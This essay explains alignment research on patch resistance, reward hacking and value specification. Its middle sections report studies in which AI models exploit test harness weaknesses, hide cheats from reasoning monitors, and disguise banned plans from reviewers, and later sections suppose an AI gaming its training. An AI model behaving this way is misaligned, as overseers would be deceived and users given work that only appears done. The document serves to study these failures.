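Arbital compares this with early AI programmers' attempts to write rules in formal logic for reasoning about a burglar alarm. An alarm means a burglar, except during an earthquake, when the shaking probably set it off. Each exception needed more exceptions. Researchers later replaced the rules with causal models, which record what can cause what and how probable each cause is. All the right conclusions follow from a few numbers in the model. The endless exceptions were a sign that the programmers had chosen the wrong kind of description and that a short one existed.

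Arbital says human values probably have no such short description, because getting one part right doesn't guarantee the rest. It presents this as an unproven thesis and notes that "patch-resistant" doesn't mean unsolvable. Even if no short description exists, a machine might learn a long one from examples, as image-recognition programs learn what a cat looks like without anyone writing it down.

### Eurisko at the war game

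A real program faced a series of bans in the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had his program Eurisko design a fleet for the 1981 Traveller tournament. In Traveller, players designed fleets of futuristic warships on a budget of a trillion credits and then fought each other. Eurisko prepared by simulating some 10,000 battles, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). Most contestants brought about 20 agile ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and it won easily.

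Some of Eurisko's designs came from a single rule of thumb, which was to have one thing fill two roles that different things normally fill. Fighters usually need a carrier to bring them to the battle, but Eurisko's fighters carried themselves and dropped the extra equipment once airborne. A fleet also had to keep some ships in the rear to carry fuel. Eurisko used warships for this, and they swapped places with damaged ships from the front.

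For 1982, the organisers banned the self-carrying fighters and a tiny, unarmed ship from Eurisko's 1981 fleet that was almost impossible to hit. They also made the swap slower. Lenat wrote that the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new trick was a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't slow the fleet down. Like the old swap, this got damaged ships out of the way. The organisers had banned particular designs, but the rule of thumb that produced them still worked.

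Johnson reports that the final rules came out only a week or so before the tournament, and that Eurisko won again. The organisers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away.

Eurisko had help from Lenat, who weeded out its mistakes and credited himself with about 60% of the 1981 win. The game also didn't involve anything as complicated as human morality. But the organisers presumably wanted an enjoyable contest between varied fleets, and their bans didn't produce one. Such a contest is much harder to define in rules than victory in a battle.

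### Learning what the bans have in common

Stuart Armstrong has suggested that a machine could treat patches as examples to generalise from. He imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase, so its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and gets a new rule each time. A better robot would identify what the rules have in common and stop breaking vases of any colour. He notes that even the first rule requires some generalising, since the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light.

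This works best when the rule people have in mind is also the simplest one that fits the examples. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But if a person rewards the robot by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than "do what the person wants", and it fits the examples just as well. Armstrong hoped that a machine given enough varied patches could learn to avoid harms that none of them mentions, but he worried that it might learn to manipulate people instead.

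Other researchers have tried to replace the list with a single measure of side effects. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *relative reachability*, which penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase of any colour makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, so the measure penalises it without needing a rule about vases.

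The comparison with doing nothing can also cause trouble. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an agent penalized for any difference from that world can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

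*Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures what the agent itself could achieve. Designers give it a set of extra goals, which can even be random. If Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at extra goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*, its adjusted reward is, apart from a scaling factor,

R(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

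where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that rushing past a vase saves time worth 2 points but breaks the vase, and that this cuts the robot's prospects at one extra goal from 10 to 0. With λ = 0.5 the penalty is 5, so the robot slows down. Because the formula counts changes in either direction, the robot also pays for becoming much more capable. That discourages it from gathering resources, so a single penalty addresses both of Arbital's sources.

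Armstrong found a way round this measure too. The robot could build a helper that does the work and also holds the robot back, so that the robot can achieve about as much as if it had done nothing. The sum covers only what the robot could achieve, so the helper's abilities don't count. Researchers have tested both measures mainly in small grids and simple games, where nothing as capable as that helper exists.

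### Telling a model not to cheat

Eurisko also gamed its own scoring. It rated its ideas by how useful they proved, and Johnson reports that the rating of one new rule of thumb kept rising. Lenat found that this rule did nothing except look for highly rated ideas and enter itself as their creator. Researchers now call this *reward hacking*, scoring well on the measured objective without doing the intended task. Language models often do it when they learn to program by trial and error, with rewards based on automatic tests.

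Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested what happens when the instructions forbid cheating. They trained four fairly small models on 1,461 hard programming problems, using test software with three known weaknesses. A program could end the tests early and report success, return an object that counts as equal to any answer, or add a settings file that turns failures into passes. Every version of the instructions described all three tricks. Some versions then requested the tricks, some permitted them, some forbade them, and some added no comment. One version of the ban added that only dangerously misaligned AIs would cheat so blatantly.

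All four models learnt to cheat under every version of the instructions, and almost every program that passed the tests was a cheat. Forbidding cheating delayed it and reduced it modestly. Hu and colleagues also had another AI check whether each model's written reasoning openly described the trick. The table gives the percentage of confirmed cheats in which the reasoning did so.

| Model | No comment on cheating | "Do not cheat" | "Only misaligned AIs cheat" |
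|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 97.7 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3 | 4.3 | 59.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100.0 | 88.6 | 89.9 |

The ban caused the smaller Qwen model to go from almost always describing its cheats to almost never doing so. The ban can't explain why the larger Qwen model hid its cheats, because it did so even when the instructions didn't mention cheating. Llama was more open about its cheating under the harsher ban than with no ban. So a ban can lead a model to conceal its cheating, but this experiment doesn't show that it usually will.

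The smaller Qwen model still identified the tricks as reward hacks in multiple-choice questions. But when Hu and colleagues asked about its own work, it tended to describe the same tricks as ways of preventing reward hacking.

These models used the forbidden tricks instead of looking for a plan just outside the ban, because the reward was the same whether or not they obeyed the instructions. Hu and colleagues had a stricter checker, immune to all three tricks, which they used only for auditing. Fixing the tests by training on this checker would have stopped those tricks but still rewarded another. In a second experiment, where the models learnt about the tricks from documents instead of instructions, some of the Qwen models' programs passed the strict checker as well, mostly by listing the expected answers to the test cases.

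Fixing one model is not always enough, either. Hu and colleagues showed cheating programs, presented as a teammate's work, to models that had not learnt to cheat in this way. With three examples from one source, Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 51.5% of its own programs, and with ten it did so in 84.9%. Claude Opus 5 used it in 15.1% and 17.4%, respectively, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. Fewer cheats got through when a model reviewed the code before submission, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

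### Bad behaviour that goes out of sight

Developers can build the ban into the reward by penalising every cheat they detect. Suppose cheating scores 1 point, honest work on a hard problem averages 0.2, and detection subtracts 2. An open cheat then scores −1. A hidden cheat detected with probability *p* averages 1 − 2*p*, which beats honest work whenever *p* is below 0.4. For a model that learns by trial and error, the hidden cheat is the nearest unblocked strategy.

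In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated at a significant rate but left the plans out of its reasoning, which removed the evidence the monitor relied on.

Bad behaviour can also become hidden even when models aren't penalised for getting caught. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also misbehaved in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They called this *emergent misalignment*. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether some proposed remedies remove emergent misalignment or only confine it to certain situations.

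One remedy is to mix the bad training examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When they trained GPT-4o on ordinary conversation mixed with 20% insecure code, it seemed fine on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the instructions asked for them as Python code.

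Another remedy, training on good examples afterwards, worked much better. After 10,000 ordinary conversations, a model first trained only on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. The rate was about ten times higher with the code format, but still only 0.41%. A developer who tested only the standard questions would have missed this remaining misalignment.

### Changing what the behaviour means

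A model that cheats against its instructions may also be learning to be the sort of system that ignores what people want. If the instructions allow the cheat, the same behaviour is a form of obedience. *Inoculation prompting* relies on this by having developers ask for the bad behaviour during training, then remove the request when they use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four kinds of flawed training data. In one experiment, they trained a small model only on programs that passed the one test shown in the question but would fail others. When each training request asked for a program of that kind, the model afterwards cheated less and solved more problems than one trained without the request. With two of the four requests they tried, the model ended up better than it had been before training. The method also reduced flattery,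 abusive language and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

The wording could matter a great deal. In the flattery test, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues checked, requests that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Developers can use this to choose a wording, but only if they know which behaviour they want to prevent.

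*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two models exploited a loophole almost every time in training, when their instructions included a hint about it, and almost never in use, when the hint was gone. Inoculation should produce this difference, but the result also means that the models still have the behaviour and that it depends on how their instructions are worded.

Dubiński and colleagues tested how similar the wording has to be. They trained GPT-4.1 on harmless personal facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, along with thousands of ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same answer format as those facts. Adding the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training instructions brought this close to zero in most training runs, unless the sentence was used again after training,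 when the rate was nearly 100%. Telling the model *never* to adopt unexpected characters also often made it answer as Hitler. A different inoculation sentence had a much narrower range of triggers. In another experiment, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's roughly halved the misbehaviour that the original sentence triggered.

Inoculation might be more dependable if developers could teach the model the idea itself beforehand. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted the idea and defended it in debates and against hostile instructions. Jose and Stastny then gave it programming problems with faulty tests, so that it learnt to cheat.

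They measured wider misalignment with Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and with two invented office scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, ordinary models that had learnt to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models whose training instructions allowed it cheated just as much, but scored about the same as models that had never learnt to cheat. The models that had read the documents did worst, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55.

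Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed because they had to overturn a link the model had already learnt between cheating and being bad. When they instead used documents to create a new link between reward hacking and particular ethical views, models that learnt to cheat did adopt those views. The explanation fits both results, but the evidence for it comes from one model and a handful of training runs. They also mention that another team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on the models it tested. At least in this experiment, the model's stated beliefs were a poor predictor of how further training would change it.

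### Ten failures and a held-out test

The best evidence that fixes can generalise comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from August 2026. In the study, AI agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. For each behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not use a stronger model's answers or any data from the benchmarks, and they had to preserve the model's general abilities.

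The agents worked to improve three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, their score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that they had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. A method that closed 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.1 on a third would score 0.43, compared with 0.63 under an ordinary average, and one that closed none of the gap on the third would score zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by stopping one type of jailbreak (a trick for getting a model to answer harmful requests) and ignoring the others.

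| Failure | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying commands hidden in data) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) | 26% |

In most cases, these figures are for the best of about 150 methods, so luck probably inflates them a little. The more important test used another benchmark for each failure, hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the original model on all ten. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and to almost all of the Petri audits.

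They did not carry over when the agents worked on only one benchmark, as we would expect from Armstrong's vases example. Several benchmarks that present the same failure in different ways give a model more reason to learn what they have in common, whereas a single benchmark may teach it only about one version of the failure, like the white vases in Armstrong's example. That they did carry over from several benchmarks also counts against the strong version of patch resistance, which holds that fixing one observed behaviour will always push it somewhere else.

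The agents sometimes tried to get around the rules themselves. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. But in ten cases, agents that had no permission to use benchmark data wrote training data that imitated it, which was about as close to the forbidden plan as they could get. In eight cases, they tried to disguise a banned plan so the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. None of these imitations or disguises reached the top three for its failure, and none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported involved cheating.

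In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Fixing one failure can make another worse, so Sonnet 5 had to address all ten together, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the fully trained version that Anthropic released. This is weaker evidence than the held-out benchmarks, because Sonnet 5 was working towards the same kind of Petri audit that produced these figures.

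The models in the main experiments were small, and nothing suggests that they were looking for ways around their training, as the AI in the happiness table does. Dubiński and colleagues' models would have passed any held-out test that didn't mention fish or ask for code. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains persist through long training on other tasks, and they point out that their agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

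## Would a clever enough machine know what we meant?

Many readers expect that a very capable machine wouldn't need a list of bans, just as a firefighter doesn't need to be told not to blow up the building. They think the machine could work out what the bans were for, and that one that couldn't do so could hardly take over the world.

### Too clever to misread

The fullest version of this objection comes from Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The nanny is a machine that maximises human pleasure by putting everyone on a drip. In a similar scenario from MIRI, a machine rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore finds such stories incoherent because the machine is supposedly too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet it believes benevolence might mean doing something violent to people against their will. Most of us would question the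 sanity of a person who proposed this, so Loosemore thinks it odd to call the machine superintelligent.

The nanny would also know that its reasoning can fail. Its abstract concepts are imprecise, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to cut searches short when it runs out of time. If its programmers tell it that the drip results from a design error, it has good reason to believe them. Loosemore argues that the story works only if the machine then answers "I don't care", and calls the assumption behind that answer the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".

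Loosemore proposes adding checking code, which compares the machine's goals with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had liked this idea but warned that a machine built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore replies that a machine that must ask before it acts would have to ask before rewiring anyone. He is right if the machine must ask before every action. But the machine in Yudkowsky's example maximises its programmers' satisfaction, and rewiring their brains increases it.

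The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar objection in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from one of his books. He thinks a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains would not cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings, because weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence. But *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes a passage in which Pinker also writes that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself". He meant that a clever machine need not have power as a goal, but the same reasoning implies that it need not have the goals its makers intended.

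A critique of Bostrom posted on the Effective Altruism Forum presents the objection as a dilemma. If "intelligence" covers everything people can do with their minds, it includes common sense, and a superintelligence would see that turning the universe into paperclips is absurd. If it covers only prediction and planning, the machine might lack common sense, but it would also lack some abilities it needs to take over. This is harder to answer than Pinker's version, because the broad sense of "intelligence" that supports Premise 4 (that people couldn't stop the machine) undermines Premise 2 (that the machine's goal will probably differ from what people want). One reader replied that a program could have common sense and still choose its actions by maximising a function that takes no account of it. A con artist, for example, may know exactly what his victims want and use that knowledge to rob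 them.

### Knowing without caring

Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave the standard reply in September 2013, in an essay whose title became a slogan, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that a superintelligence would understand a wish, probably better than the person making it, but that whether it acted on that understanding would depend on its goals.

Suppose the drip would produce 100 units of pleasure and ordinary help would produce 40. The nanny is 99% sure that its programmers would regard the drip as a disaster, worth −1,000 to them, and gives a 1% chance that they would value it at 100. If its utility is simply the amount of pleasure, then

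EU(drip) = 100, EU(help) = 40

and it chooses the drip. What it knows about its programmers' wishes doesn't enter the calculation. If its utility is instead whatever the programmers would value, and they value ordinary help at 40, then

EU(drip) = 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (−1,000) = −989, EU(help) = 40

and it helps. The two machines have the same beliefs and are equally intelligent.

The nanny therefore doesn't have to think itself infallible. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore, describes a machine that listens to the protests, believes them, and accepts that its programmers now consider its goal a mistake, but acts no differently. MIRI has compared such a machine to people, who can learn that natural selection favoured sexual pleasure because it led to reproduction and still see nothing wrong with contraception.

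Someone might then suggest telling the machine to do what people mean. In reply, Bensinger imagined programmers writing the goals of a fairly simple "seed" AI, which would later improve itself into a superintelligence. The seed wouldn't understand "do what we mean", so the programmers would have to translate the phrase into criteria it could use. If one of those criteria were slightly wrong, the machine would still be following it when it became clever enough to notice the mistake and know how to correct it, but it would have no reason to do so.

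This answers the claim that a capable machine *must* do what people meant, but it doesn't show that such a machine probably won't. Loosemore also rejected the kind of design the stories assume, which reasons in explicit statements and maximises a calculated utility. He pointed out that nobody had built a machine of that kind with general human-level intelligence. He preferred systems in which many simple parts settle on an answer that roughly satisfies many weak constraints. Such systems would take account of context in their goals as well as in their thinking, and he cited the world's people, about seven billion of them, as working examples.

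Today's language models are closer to Loosemore's preferred design than to the one he criticised, and his doubts about hand-written goals look reasonable. But many of the seven billion people he cites as examples understand what others want and ignore it. A commenter on Loosemore also objected that the drip and the jars are only illustrations, so ruling them out leaves many other possible failures. The commenter acknowledged that Loosemore was also making a broader claim, that some designs would generally make a machine careful and benevolent. If true, that would be a premise-level fix, but it needs evidence about how those designs behave.

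### What Barnett argued

Language models learn in a different order from Bensinger's seed. They first learn about language and human wishes together, from huge amounts of text, and developers then train them to follow instructions. By the time anyone tries to give a model a goal, it already understands "do what we mean" fairly well.

Some people at MIRI hadn't expected machines to understand language so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a comment saying that controlling the Earth's destiny would be "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". The comment was mainly about how quickly one ability would follow the other, but his praise suggests he didn't expect a long period in which machines understood English and were still fairly weak. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted GPT-4's grasp of language at that stage of AI development.

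In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel pointed out that nobody can write down precisely how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter, yet machines have learnt to do both through training. He asked why human preferences should be different.

The longest dispute followed Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Barnett's argument goes roughly like this:

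1. A machine can fail to do what people want because its instructions leave something out, or because it doesn't aim to do what even perfect instructions describe.
2. MIRI's earlier writing treated both problems as hard. It called the problem of complete instructions *value identification*, which means specifying a function that judges outcomes as people would.
3. A machine that merely understands human values doesn't solve value identification, because it might lie or stay silent. People need a function whose answers they can see and use.
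4. GPT-4 comes close to providing one. It can tell people which outcomes are good or bad about as well as an ordinary person, and it usually does what they intended.
5. Developers could soon use the answers of a later model as the missing function. They would still have to get a machine to care about it.
6. One of the two problems has therefore turned out easier than MIRI suggested, and its researchers should become more optimistic about alignment.

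For the second step, Barnett quotes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cites Soares's talk about Mickey's broom, where the first difficulty Soares named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

Barnett expected critics to reply that alignment requires far better moral judgment than an ordinary person's. He thinks this reply would change the original standard. In the essay about the burning building, Yudkowsky wrote that a finite message could describe "all the judgments you would make". Barnett takes this to mean the judgments of an ordinary person, whose brain already contains what the wish requires.

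### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected superintelligences to have trouble predicting human approval. He thought the difficulty had always been getting something into a machine's preferences, not its predictions, and that the complexity of human values made this harder. In his view, better prediction helps only as much as smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well include such bearings, but the lack of them isn't what makes it impossible.

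Barnett answered that he had explicitly avoided claiming that MIRI expected machines not to understand people. Another participant then summarized the dispute in a way Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. According to this summary, MIRI argued that human values are complicated, so a machine is unlikely to end up caring about them by chance. Barnett responded that a very short instruction can now point to them, since a program can call GPT and ask what is good.

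Bensinger objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves part of alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a person on the phone would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and have all its information. They have a good point about speed and context, but it doesn't explain why the machine would act on the advice.

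Bensinger also expects good beliefs to come more easily than good preferences, because a machine with false beliefs makes mistakes. A defect that spoils its reasoning about economics will probably spoil its reasoning about chemistry too, but caring less about people needn't make it worse at either subject. A critic replied that developers can correct preferences just as directly, since a badly behaved model will perform poorly in training if half the examples reward good conduct.

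Bensinger answered with the example of an AI that developers train to make diamonds, but which wants to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds now will help it calculate more digits later, it will make as many diamonds in training as an AI that wants to make diamonds. Training can correct bad behavior that someone sees, but this AI shows none. The example doesn't show that training is likely to produce such an AI. That depends on which goals the training method tends to find first, and whether the model can already take its own training into account when it plans.

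Soares disputed the fourth step of Barnett's argument. He agreed that GPT-4 could answer ordinary moral questions, such as what to do when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. But he thought the hard part of specifying values was finding a goal that stays good when a very powerful machine pursues it, and that ordinary people can't state such a goal directly either. He thought careful people could solve much of this indirectly, by pointing the machine at what they would want instead of describing it, and he estimated that choosing the right goal was less than a fifth of the whole problem.

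Barnett's quotations show that MIRI treated specifying values as a real difficulty that needed research. This is compatible with the replies that it was always the smaller difficulty. If choosing the goal is a fifth of the problem, solving it completely still leaves four-fifths, so Soares would have reason to become only a little more optimistic. A reader who had learnt from the parables that bad wording was most of the danger should change their mind much more.

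Yudkowsky saw a little good news in language models, because developers might find a way to make readable sentences central to how a machine thinks. But he thought it much worse news that the models came from deep learning, whose results people find very hard to interpret.

### A note on the old essay

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his 2007 essay to say that it shouldn't be used as evidence of what MIRI thought machines couldn't understand. He pointed out that the Outcome Pump, the essay's main example, isn't an AI, and that an essay about the limits of AIs would have used one.

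A commenter agreed that readers had misinterpreted the parable, but answered that it is plainly about AI even though the pump has no mind. The essay begins by sorting genies into types, including intelligent ones, and describes the pump as a genie for which no wish is safe. In another 2007 essay, Yudkowsky linked to it while criticising people who make wishes "to the genie of an imagined AI".

Another reader, reviewing Barnett, described what people in the field used to believe. They expected a superintelligence to be able to extract human values into a convenient form, but also to kill everyone, so its ability would be no use to them. They thought nothing weaker could do it. By 2023 a language model had done it approximately, and nobody had died. The reviewer thought many people had really changed their minds, perhaps when GPT-3 appeared, and had since forgotten doing so.

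Barnett and Yudkowsky argued again under the 2007 essay. Barnett called its subject outer alignment and argued that language models had made that problem easier. Yudkowsky rejected the label because it is newer than the essay. The essay's narrow point was that simple physical descriptions, such as distance from the centre of a building, don't capture what people want. Barnett agreed with that point but disputed the larger argument that people had used it to support.

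The essay's text supports Yudkowsky's account of what it claims. It never denies that a machine could understand people, and its example, a pump that accepts only physical measurements, can't test whether one could. But his note goes too far in treating the absence of an AI from the example as proof that the essay isn't about AI. The essay doesn't discuss the years before superintelligence, so it can't settle what MIRI believed about them.

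### Stating it, training on it, acting on it

The dispute is easier to follow as three separate claims: that a machine can state what people want, that developers can use its statements as a training target, and that the trained machine then acts on what people want. Evidence for one claim may have little bearing on the others.

There is very strong evidence that machines can state what people want in ordinary cases. A language model asked how to get someone out of a burning building won't suggest blowing it up, and it can explain why. The question remains open for cases where people have no settled answer themselves, such as what a superintelligence should do with its power. In 2023 Soares predicted that upcoming models trained only on text from before 1990 would not come up with the indirect approaches that alignment researchers have since proposed. Training such a model would test whether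 it can work out new ideas about values instead of repeating published ones.

Using those statements in training is harder, because training searches for whatever the judge rates highly. Suppose a language model judges plans well, except that it rates one disastrous plan in 10,000 above every good one. A system that considers ten plans at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. A system that considers 100,000 has a chance of

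1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

and if it picks the plan with the highest rating, it picks a disaster. A judge as reliable as an ordinary person may therefore be good enough to advise someone but not to guide a powerful search. Barnett is more hopeful. He thinks it is usually easier to check a plan than to produce one, and that developers can use simpler tools to help the judge.

The experiments in the previous section gave mixed results. Hu and colleagues' models learnt to exploit weaknesses in the tests that scored them, but Chen and colleagues' training methods also improved behaviour on tests that the methods' inventors hadn't seen. An imperfect target can therefore teach something useful, but its reliability depends on how hard the system searches for flaws in it, and a more capable system can search harder.

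The evidence is most mixed on whether a trained machine acts on what people want. Barnett restated his argument a year after his essay and put most weight on behaviour. He wrote that people had worried about machines that follow a flawed goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users meant. This is a stronger argument than pointing to good answers about ethics, because it is about what the models do. It counts heavily against the view that every general-purpose AI would behave like Mickey's broom.

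Hu and colleagues' smaller Qwen model is a small-scale, imperfect example of knowing without caring. It could identify the cheats when asked about them in multiple-choice questions, but it still used them, and it tended not to recognise them in its own work.

Some of Barnett's critics went further and argued that language models only predict what a well-meaning assistant would write. One participant asked how anybody could know this, since a model that reliably helps people might prefer to help them in every sense that matters. Nobody in the exchange had a test that could settle this. For safety, it matters more whether the good behaviour continues when the model gains new abilities or could benefit from behaving badly, and researchers can at least partly test that.

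A model's motives may not have to match a person's exactly. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares them to the way image classifiers see. Tiny changes to a picture can fool a classifier when they wouldn't fool a person, yet classifiers may still be reliable enough for real work. The same essay calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs to turn down chances to take power if they are smarter than people and have strange motives. Unlike a classifier's rare mistake, which usually produces one wrong label, the result could be permanent if such an AI took power even once.

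### "Do what I mean" as a fix

The essay about the burning building contains a version of this fix. Yudkowsky wrote that the only safe genie is one that shares all the wisher's standards of judgment, and that its owner could just say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". The owner wouldn't need to say even that, since the genie would already be trying to do it.

Telling a machine to do what people mean is only a story-level fix if the machine has some other final goal. The nanny would understand the instruction and keep pursuing its own goal. Making "do what people mean" the machine's final goal would be a premise-level fix, because Premise 2 would then be false for that machine. It would also weaken Premise 3, since people generally mean to stay able to correct their machines, and a machine with this goal would have a reason to let them.

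AI companies now write something like this into their guidance. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, is founded on faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value and treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what that is. They should do this within firm limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

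Anthropic's constitution describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. It relies more on judgment than on rules, explaining Anthropic's reasons at length and setting only a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, partly because training might have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing.

A broom that followed either document would stop when the cauldron was full, because Mickey obviously wants a dry floor too. The documents address the part of Premise 2 in which designers specify the wrong goal. They are much better specifications than "fill the cauldron" or a list of banned plans, since a model can apply them to situations that nobody listed. They also have to specify whose intentions count. A machine that did whatever its user meant would help a user who wanted to poison someone, which is one reason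 for OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's prohibitions.

Whether the machine acquires a different goal in training, the other part of Premise 2, depends on what developers do with the document. Suppose they ask a model to repair a program, and a grader scores the result for faithfulness to the request. A model whose goal is to do what people mean will get high scores, but so will one whose goal is to do what the grader will *think* they meant. The two behave identically until the grader makes a mistake. If the second model hides a fault and the grader misses it, the model gets the reward for an honest repair, and training makes it more likely to hide faults in future.

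Developers can look for this difference by planting faults that they know about but the grader doesn't. They can then check whether the model reports or hides each fault, and reward it according to the facts. The faults would have to vary enough that the model doesn't just learn to recognise planted ones. Developers would also have to repeat the checks after further training, because Dubiński and colleagues found bad behaviour that appeared only with particular topics or formats.

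OpenAI is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter, which might help them apply the principles to new cases. Jose and Stastny's experiment is a reason for caution, because the idea their model had learnt from documents didn't protect it when later training rewarded cheating. A model that can explain the Model Spec perfectly has shown that it knows what OpenAI meant, but developers still need to see what it does when following the Spec would reduce its reward and it has reason to think nobody will find out.

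## Is the argument behind the parables sound?

The argument behind a parable may be weak even if a fix to the story doesn't address it. Critics have raised objections to each of the five premises that are unrelated to production caps or stop buttons, and some doubt that anyone could test the argument.

### Any goal at all

Premise 1, that a highly intelligent machine can have almost any final goal, is hard to refute because it is such a modest claim. Someone who thinks moral understanding always brings good motives can deny it, but must then explain people like the con artist in the last section.

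A better objection is that people easily go from the premise that a machine could want anything to treating its goal as a random pick from everything it could want. Gallow notes that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the countless other possible desires. Gallow also asks why an intelligent system needs desires at all, since it might direct air traffic without wanting anything.

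Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, relies on a more modest reading of Premise 1, that a very capable system won't necessarily have any particular goal. On this reading, Premise 1 only removes a reason for reassurance, and the reason for worry has to come from Premise 2. Tarsney also expects people to build goal-directed systems on purpose, because a machine that can carry out complex plans by itself can replace human labour.

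### How wrong does the goal have to be?

Premise 2 is that a very capable machine's goal will probably differ from what people want. Almost any goal differs a little, but a small difference need not be dangerous. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a misaligned machine that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. The argument works only if the machine cares far too little about people losing control of their future, or cares so much about something else that it outweighs that loss.

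Thorstad doesn't think the usual examples come close. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another learnt to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests. These were very simple systems, and Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. As an illustration, Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

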